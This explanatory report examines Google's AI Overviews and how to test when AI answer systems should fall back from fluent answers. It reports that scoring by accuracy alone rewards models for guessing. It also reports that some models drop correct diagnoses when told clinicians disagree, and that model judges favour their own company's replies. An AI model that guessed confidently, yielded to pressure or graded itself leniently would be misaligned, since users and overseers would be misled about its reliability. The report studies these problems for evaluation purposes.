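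Google did not reliably withhold summaries during news events. On April 2, when the Artemis II Moon mission launched, 32.1% of searches produced one. Many of those queries may have asked for settled background facts, so this does not prove that Google broke its own rule on breaking news.

The decision to show a summary was fairly stable. When the program entered the same query on different days, consecutive results agreed on whether to show one 95.9% of the time. If each search had an independent 13.7% chance of a summary, consecutive results would agree about 76% of the time. The content was much less stable. When both searches produced a summary, the text was identical in only 0.06% of cases, and the set of cited pages was identical in 0.24%. Trending topics change quickly, which explains some of this. Still, a summary that is sound one day may have different wording and sources the next.

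### How well do the sources support the summaries?

The table breaks down the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues counted as unsupported.

| Problem | Share of all claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No cited page mentions the claim | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are available on AXS |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the source describes a flyby) |
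| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another source gives 2023) |

The errors were unevenly spread. The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of the summaries and fewer than half the claims in 2.7%. Support was highest for health, at 94.8% of claims, followed by politics at 93.7%. Google may apply stricter standards to these topics, though the health figure comes from at most 74 summaries.

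The 11.0% figure is probably too high. The program did not read pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites, which the summaries often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Also, only 48.2% of claims in the climate category appeared to have support, largely because weather pages had changed by the time the program read them.

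The language model Grok 4.1 Fast extracted and checked the claims. Its labels matched human judgments on 98 of 100 sampled claims, but it missed about a sixth of the facts in the summaries when extracting claims. The queries are a poor sample of ordinary searches, since all were trending in the United States and about half were about sports. None of these figures measures how often the summaries are wrong, because an unsupported claim can be true and a supported one can repeat a source's mistake.

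### Are good sources enough?

Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of the websites cited in the summaries with that of the websites on the first page of results. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines several credibility ratings and gives Reuters 1.00 and Facebook 0.41. The cited websites averaged 0.73 and the first-page links 0.61.

This advantage comes from less credible links lower on the results page. About half of all first-page links led to social media or other user-generated content, compared with 14.2% of the summaries' citations. The top link averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the summaries' sources on the same queries, so a reader who opens only the first result may reach a slightly more credible website than the summary's average source. However, the scores cover only some websites and rate their general reputation, and a reputable website can still report a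 weak study.

On average, 29.8% of the websites the summaries cited did not appear on the first page of results. These websites had slightly higher credibility scores than the cited websites that did appear there, so a summary can lead readers to good sources they would otherwise miss.

The study concludes that source quality and faithfulness are "largely independent", so choosing better websites would not by itself make the summaries more faithful. This fits the earlier distinction between errors in the source and errors made in summarizing it.

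The evidence that source quality and faithfulness are independent is thin, though. Xu and colleagues report no correlation, but some of their figures suggest a link. The five topics with the best-supported claims all had average source scores of at least 0.737. Shopping and technology had scores below 0.63 and less support, even after the researchers removed queries about live information. The researchers also warn in their conclusion that relying more on user-generated content would lower faithfulness, which assumes a connection. A safer reading is that a developer can't rely on a website's reputation instead of checking the summary against the page.

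### Longer summaries and moving links

During 2026, Google began showing some AI Overviews in full, without requiring users to click "Show more". In August, Kerns (2026) found that definition searches on a desktop computer produced fully expanded summaries (*Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode*). Many filled the browser window, so Kerns had to scroll to reach the linked results. On phones, Google still shortened the summaries. By November, Google was expanding the summaries for all definition searches, according to *Google Search Expanding AI Overview Definitions By Default* (Schwartz, 2026).

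Robby Stein of Google told Schwartz in August that summaries expand only "for topics where our systems determine it to be most useful". Definitions are a sensible place to start, since reference works mostly agree on them and errors usually do little harm. But a summary may be useful on topics where the evidence is weak. People would find a clear answer about magnesium in pregnancy useful, for example, but the trials do not support one.

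In May, Google also began placing links beside the text they relate to and showing the website or page name when a desktop user hovers over one, according to 9to5Google's *Google making links in AI Mode and AI Overviews*. On October 15, it announced more links within its AI answers and said it would aim to place them higher up. Gangwar (2026) adds in *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites* that Google was testing a section for official websites at the top of AI Mode responses. For a question about a government form or a company's refund policy, this section would put the most authoritative page ahead of the generated text.

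Outside measurements of AI Overviews show the opposite trend. *Google Pushing Links In AI Overviews Further Down The AI-Generated Answer* (Schwartz, 2026) reports data from Peec AI, a company that tracks AI search results. The share of AI Overviews with their first link in the first third of the text fell from 76.8% on September 21 to 51.8% on November 20. The measure covers only the first link, so Google may still have added more links overall.

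Google has not released figures showing whether the changes lead more people to open sources. When asked for click data, it told Schwartz that it would "introduce additional metrics over time" (*Google Updates Links In AI Mode & AI Overviews Again*, 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the new links have reversed any of the drop in clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured.

Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, said in an interview that people want "AI and the web" (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *Google Says Users Don't Just Want AI*). She said that a page giving the time zone in Japan is easy to replace, but that people who follow fashion still want to hear from other people. This distinction is based on what readers enjoy or need from a source, and does not address questions on which sources conflict.

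According to an older version of Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, users cannot turn the summaries off, but they can select a "Web" filter after searching to see only text links.

A British rule whose main obligations took effect on December 3, 2026, requires Google to give publishers a choice about its AI features. PPC Land reports that the resulting setting removes an entire website from AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers who lose visitors to the summaries have a reason to use it. If enough reliable websites opt out, a question could become a data void for the summary even though the ordinary results still list good pages. Google would then need to compare the sources available for a summary with those in the full results before deciding whether to show one.

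## How should fallback behavior be tested?

A developer can test fallback behavior directly by giving the system questions with good, weak and missing evidence and recording which form of answer it gives. People outside the company have less access. For example, they can only use search results to infer when Google withholds a summary. Most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) only count right answers, which rewards a system for never falling back to a more limited answer.

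### Why accuracy rewards guessing

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a system answers correctly. "I don't know" therefore scores zero, the same as a wrong answer, and a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web page about OpenAI's research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

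| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the research paper behind the page, found that nine of ten influential benchmarks give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but its grading guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the expected score when the search finds nothing useful.

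### Stating the cost of an error

The paper's remedy is to tell the model how the test will score it. The tester picks a confidence target *t* and adds an instruction to each question: answer only if you are more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is Chow's rule in reverse, since the tester chooses the threshold first and works out the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above it. Targets of 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90 give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.)

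Rescoring the two OpenAI models this way gives the following points per 100 questions.

| Confidence target | Penalty for an error | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini | Always declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | −51 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −201 | −56 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −651 | −212 | 0 |

A penalty of just 0.05 points would put the more careful model ahead. At the three higher targets, both models do worse than one that never answers. But the models' instructions didn't mention a penalty, so these scores don't show how the models would have behaved if the instructions had included one.

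In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tested four models on the 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without a simple safeguard. With the safeguard, the model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring not stated: alone / with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1: alone / with safeguard |
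|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but a developer who judged it only by accuracy would have rejected it every time. The safeguard raised every score when the penalty was stated.

All four models declined more often as the target rose. This is more encouraging than the experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which stated penalties hardly changed what models did. But without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they were still far too confident.

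Stating the rules also separates what a model knows from how willing it is to guess. When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison of small models, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%. When they told both models to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, 21.8% to 20.2%.

The method has limits, some of which the researchers acknowledge. Users rarely state a confidence target, so a model might be careful only when the instructions mention a penalty. The scoring also allows only three outcomes (right, wrong and declined), so it has no category for a hedged summary or a page of excerpts.

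If a test of a system that answers from documents scores only the answer, a right answer earns full credit even when the retrieved text doesn't support it. For example, a system that read one of the conflicting magnesium trials and answered "no" for pregnancy might be right, but it would still have stated more than its evidence allowed. To catch this, the test has to record the state of the evidence as well as the answer.

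### Crossing the evidence with the form

Suppose a tester has 100 questions. The retrieved text is sufficient for 60, partial for 25, and irrelevant for 15. The tester counts how often each of two systems gives a full answer, treating any fluent answer as full.

| Evidence | Questions | Full answers, system A | Full answers, system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 60 | 57 | 42 |
| Partial | 25 | 15 | 3 |
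| None | 15 | 6 | 1 |

Only the 40 questions without sufficient evidence can reveal unsafe synthesis, and only the other 60 can reveal needless fallback:

unsafe synthesis: A = (15 + 6)/40 = 52.5%, B = (3 + 1)/40 = 10%

needless fallback: A = (60 − 57)/60 = 5%, B = (60 − 42)/60 = 30%

Neither system makes fewer of both errors, so the choice depends on how harmful each error is. If an unsafe synthesis does harm *u* and a needless fallback does harm *n*, the total harm is 21*u* + 3*n* for A and 4*u* + 18*n* for B. B is better when 17*u* > 15*n*, which means an unsafe synthesis is more than about 0.88 times as harmful as a needless fallback. This is almost certainly true for medical questions.

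That figure depends on the mix of questions. A test needs plenty of questions with poor evidence, but a product may get few of them. Suppose that of every 100 real questions, 90 had sufficient evidence, 7 had partial evidence and 3 had none. With the same behavior, A would produce about 5.4 unsafe syntheses and 4.5 needless fallbacks, and B would produce about 1.0 and 27. B would then be better only if an unsafe synthesis did more than about 5.2 times as much harm as a needless fallback. Testers should therefore publish the two rates separately so that developers can apply them to their own traffic.

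The sample should also be larger than 40 questions, because 4 errors in 40 give a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 23% for B's rate of unsafe synthesis.

Counting only full answers treats the other three forms as equally safe. The next table splits B's results by form. It assumes that partial evidence supports a hedged summary and that the system should give only links when it finds nothing relevant.

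| Evidence (best form) | Fluent | Hedged | Quoted | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient (fluent) | 42 | 12 | 4 | 2 |
| Partial (hedged) | 3 | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| None (links) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |

In each row, answers to the left of the best form are unsafe syntheses and answers to the right are needless fallbacks. B's unsafe syntheses rise from 4 to 10 of 40 (25%) because, when it had no relevant evidence, it wrote hedged summaries for four questions and quoted passages for two others. Its needless fallbacks are now 27 of the 85 questions where a fallback was possible (32%). A tester can also weight the errors, since replacing a fluent answer with links wastes more than replacing it with a hedged summary.

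The evidence labels should describe what the search returned, not what the collection contains. If the search misses a good page, the system is right to fall back, and the tester should count the miss as a search error. People should assign the labels without seeing the system's answers, because a convincing answer can make thin evidence look sufficient.

### Changing only the evidence

A system that steps down more often on questions with weak evidence may be reacting to harder or stranger questions rather than to the evidence. *CLADE* (Rayeed and colleagues) addresses this by editing pages while keeping the question fixed. A developer can do the same with several kinds of edit.

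| Edit | What the system should do | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence that answers the question | Step down | It guesses or answers from memory |
| Add an equally good source that disagrees | Give a hedged summary, or excerpts from both sides | It picks a side |
| Add a second copy of the same source | Keep the same form | It counts pages instead of studies |
| Reword the question | Keep the same form | It reacts to the wording, as Google's summaries did with the liver test queries |

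The magnesium trials could be used for this kind of test. The developer first gives the system only the trial by Araújo and colleagues and asks what it found. If the developer deletes the sentence with the results, the system should fall back to less synthesis. If the question is whether magnesium works in pregnancy, the system should summarize the disagreement once the trial by Supakatisant and Phupong is added. In a legal test, the added source must have equal authority, since a contrary ruling from a lower court should not change the response.

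Evaluators should report the share of pairs in which the system behaves correctly both before and after the edit. If they scored only the edited versions, a system that always steps down would get full marks. In the deletion test, a system that stepped down at random half the time would pass 25% of pairs, so evaluators should compare scores with that baseline.

Careless edits to test messages can make the results meaningless. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) tested medical chatbots by deleting the second half of the user's last message. Of the 33 edited messages Afrasyab then inspected, 24 broke off in the middle of a word, which reveals the deletion. Fourteen could still be answered, and seven were rewriting or administrative tasks that did not require medical caution.

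A multiple-choice set in the same study had a more serious flaw. After a program removed the background from 200 questions, all four models were scored as failing to notice on 86–92% of them, but the questions were so short that the models could often answer without the background. Afrasyab recommends deleting one named fact, such as a patient's kidney function, and leaving a message that still reads naturally. A person should then confirm that the answer depends on that fact.

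Another useful edit adds an opinion without adding evidence. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the findings from 1,035 medical cases and asked for a diagnosis of each. They then told the model that other people favored a particular wrong diagnosis and asked it to reconsider. Models could say they were unsure at either point.

When the wrong opinion came from "experienced clinicians", final accuracy was 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points lower than when it came from neighbors with no medical training. When models abandoned a correct diagnosis, they switched to a wrong one more often than they admitted doubt. When only the description of the source changed, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbors.

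A model can reasonably hedge its diagnosis when a real clinician disagrees, because the disagreement is a sign that something may be wrong, but disagreement alone is not a reason to replace the diagnosis. Most of the models tested were small or specialized, so leading models may be less likely to switch.

### Finding the point where answering should begin

An edited pair shows whether a system reacts to one change. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, published in September, test whether it starts answering at the right moment as evidence accumulates. They give the model the same question with four sets of text:

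- **C0:** unrelated or barely related text
- **C1:** text on the right subject that lacks a necessary fact
- **C2:** just enough to support the answer
- **C3:** the same support plus extra or harmless material

The model should abstain at C0 and C1 and answer at C2 and C3. To test this, the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to abstaining and to the start of the right answer. Their main measure, flip accuracy, is the share of questions for which answering becomes more probable than abstaining for the first time at C2.

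They built 2,400 training chains from three sets of questions that require combining facts, and trained one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, in four ways.

| Training method | Abstains at C0 and C1 | Prefers to answer at C2 | Still prefers to answer at C3 | Flip accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain training (the new method) | 93.4% | 83.3% | 71.9% | 80.7% |
| Special rejection token | 92.5% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 78.1% |
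| "Sure" or "unsure" labels | 90.4% | 57.0% | 45.6% | 41.2% |
| Answers only | 0% | 100% | 65.8% | 0% |

The model trained only on answers scored best on ordinary questions, where the text always contained the answer, so a standard test would have ranked it first. But on separate questions that the text could not answer, it gave unsupported answers 77.8% of the time, compared with 9.5% for chain training and 10.1% for the rejection token.

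Flip accuracy doesn't fully capture needless fallback. Chain training scored highest, but it more often failed to answer when the evidence became sufficient, and it often became less likely to answer when given more support. A developer who wants to avoid needless fallback might prefer the rejection token. The 2.6-point gap in flip accuracy comes from a single training run of each method, so another run could reverse it.

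A tester could easily extend the chains to cover four forms of response, expecting links at C0, excerpts or a hedged summary at C1, and a fluent answer at C2 and C3. Adding a fifth set of text that contradicts the answer should return the system to a hedged summary. Chains of steadily improving evidence can't test this fallback.

### What the benchmarks have found

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Meta, is the broadest test of abstention. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions in total. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on recent events, or leave out a necessary detail. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. The datasets also include answerable questions, so that a model can't succeed by always refusing.

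The researchers made some of the unanswerable questions by deleting everything before the final question in math and science problems. Models often made up the missing information and solved the problem anyway.

The 20 models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the pattern is still a useful warning. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less, on average, than the models they were built from, even on math. Allowing one of them to reason for longer raised its accuracy on math and science questions but left abstention the same or made it worse. The reasoning text often included doubts that the final answer left out, so testers should grade the final answer, since that is what the reader sees.

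Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards only correct final answers, the incentive Kalai and colleagues describe. An instruction listing the situations that call for abstention helped both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many needless refusals.

RefusalBench, also from 2025, is closer to the problem of fallback because it tests answers from retrieved passages. It uses 176 kinds of edit, at three strengths, to make passages ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. It tested more than 30 models, and when a question involved several documents, even the leading models at the time handled refusal correctly in less than half of cases.

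HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI, grades the content of a reply, not just whether the model answered. It has 5,000 conversations, and a language model grades the replies against criteria written by doctors. Some criteria concern uncertainty or missing context. A model can earn points for asking a necessary question or lose them for including something harmful.

Recent models do very well on the simpler criteria in Afrasyab's study. On 50 unedited conversations, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash met between 91% and 98% of the weighted criteria. After text was deleted from the conversations, the same models still gave confident answers to a substantial share of the messages, though the size of that share depended on who did the grading.

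### Who grades the answers?

In a study published in July 2026, Afrasyab first had GPT-5.5 judge all the replies to the edited messages. A reply passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable doubt or asked a clarifying question. Afrasyab then had all four models judge the same replies. The table shows the share of replies that failed because they were too confident. The last column comes from a separate test that needs no judge and uses 300 multiple-choice questions with the patient's details removed.

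| Model | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by the three other companies' models | Multiple choice: picked a diagnosis or treatment anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14% | 30% | 17.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 16% | 21% | 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28% | 33% | 12.7% |

GPT-5.5 ranked second safest when it judged itself and third when the other models judged it, partly because it was the most lenient judge overall. After adjusting for that leniency, Afrasyab estimated that GPT-5.5 passed its own replies about 10 points more often than expected. This could be chance, since each model had only 50 replies, but the four judges taken together showed a bias toward their own company's model.

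The order is almost reversed in the last column. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most careful in conversation and the least careful in multiple choice, even though it was told that one option might be "not enough information". Developers can therefore learn little from a multiple-choice test about how a system will behave when it writes freely.

The judges were also more lenient than doctors. Two independent clinicians reviewed 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. One passed 52% and the other 70%, while the four judges passed between 66% and 84%. Of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician failed, GPT-5.5 also failed only 7.

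Adding judges helped only when the rule for combining their verdicts was strict. When a reply passed if at least half the judges approved it, the panel caught 8 of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician had failed. When a single objection was enough to fail a reply, the panel caught 16 of the 24 but wrongly failed 3 of the 26 that the clinician had passed. Even when all four judges approved a reply, the clinician disagreed about a quarter of the time.

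Such figures allow a rough correction. If a judge catches a share *d* of the bad replies and wrongly fails a share *e* of the good ones, then

true failure rate = (measured rate − *e*) / (*d* − *e*)

Suppose a judge fails 20% of a new set of replies. The corrected rate is about 64% if the judge is GPT-5.5 (*d* = 7/24, *e* = 1/26) and about 15% if it is the strict panel (*d* = 16/24, *e* = 3/26). Fifty replies are far too few to rely on either estimate, and a judge's error rates may change with the questions. Still, a report that gives only the judge's number is hard to interpret, because the same 20% can correspond to very different corrected rates.

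*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could identify medical answers that left out something important. On 540 answers that clinicians had checked, the best score was 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When a model and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. Models like these can't reliably judge whether a system has dropped a warning that the reader needed.

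In Fang and colleagues' study, the judge only had to match a written diagnosis to one of several options. Two doctors rechecked a sample, and their ratings confirmed just 68.7% of the matches the judge had accepted.

A developer who uses automatic grading should therefore avoid having a model judge a system from the same company, or at least add another judge. Experts should grade a random sample of the same answers, and the developer should publish how often the judge agrees with them. The experts need written rules too. The two clinicians disagreed on 13 of the 50 replies, perhaps because one expected a model to ask before advising and the other accepted conditional advice. Both policies are defensible, and the developer has to choose one before grading begins.

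Editing the evidence makes the judge's job easier. A tester who knows that a passage no longer contains the answer also knows in advance which form the response should take. The judge only has to identify which form the system gave, and a program can check whether quotations match the source. The judge will still make some errors. In AbstentionBench, the judge only had to recognize whether a reply was an abstention, and it was right 88% of the time.

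### Was the fallback any use?

Most of these tests classify each reply as an answer or an abstention. AbstentionBench counts "I don't know", a reply full of caveats and a partial answer all as abstentions. If some of a system's good hedged summaries were not counted as abstentions, it could improve its score by replacing them with flat refusals. Afrasyab's pass-or-fail criterion has the opposite weakness, because it can fail a sensible reply that gives safety advice and states what the advice depends on.

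Few tests check whether a fallback helped the reader. A system that responds to weak evidence with three irrelevant quotations gets the same credit as one that quotes the two trials that disagree. Each form needs its own check:

- **Hedged summary:** Does it give the right reason for the doubt, and does it still report what the evidence does support?
- **Quoted excerpts:** Do they bear on the question, include the conditions that limit them, and represent both sides of a conflict?
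- **Links only:** Does at least one of the first few pages answer the question, or show that nobody knows?

A stronger test is to show readers the fallback response and measure what they conclude. For questions with a known answer, the tester can measure how many readers find it and how long they take. When the evidence conflicts, readers should conclude that the matter is unsettled, so the tester can ask how sure they are. Readers should be free to ignore the sources, as they do in ordinary use, because a list of links that helps paid participants may not help people who never open them.

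The results can change which system is better. In the earlier comparison, B stepped down needlessly on 18 questions and A on 3. Suppose readers still found the answer in 12 of B's fallbacks and 2 of A's. If only the remaining failures count, B has 6 and A has 1. B is then better when 17*u* > 5*n*, which means an unsafe synthesis is more than about 0.29 times as bad as a failed fallback. The earlier threshold was 0.88, and it would have stayed close to that if B's fallbacks had been useless refusals.
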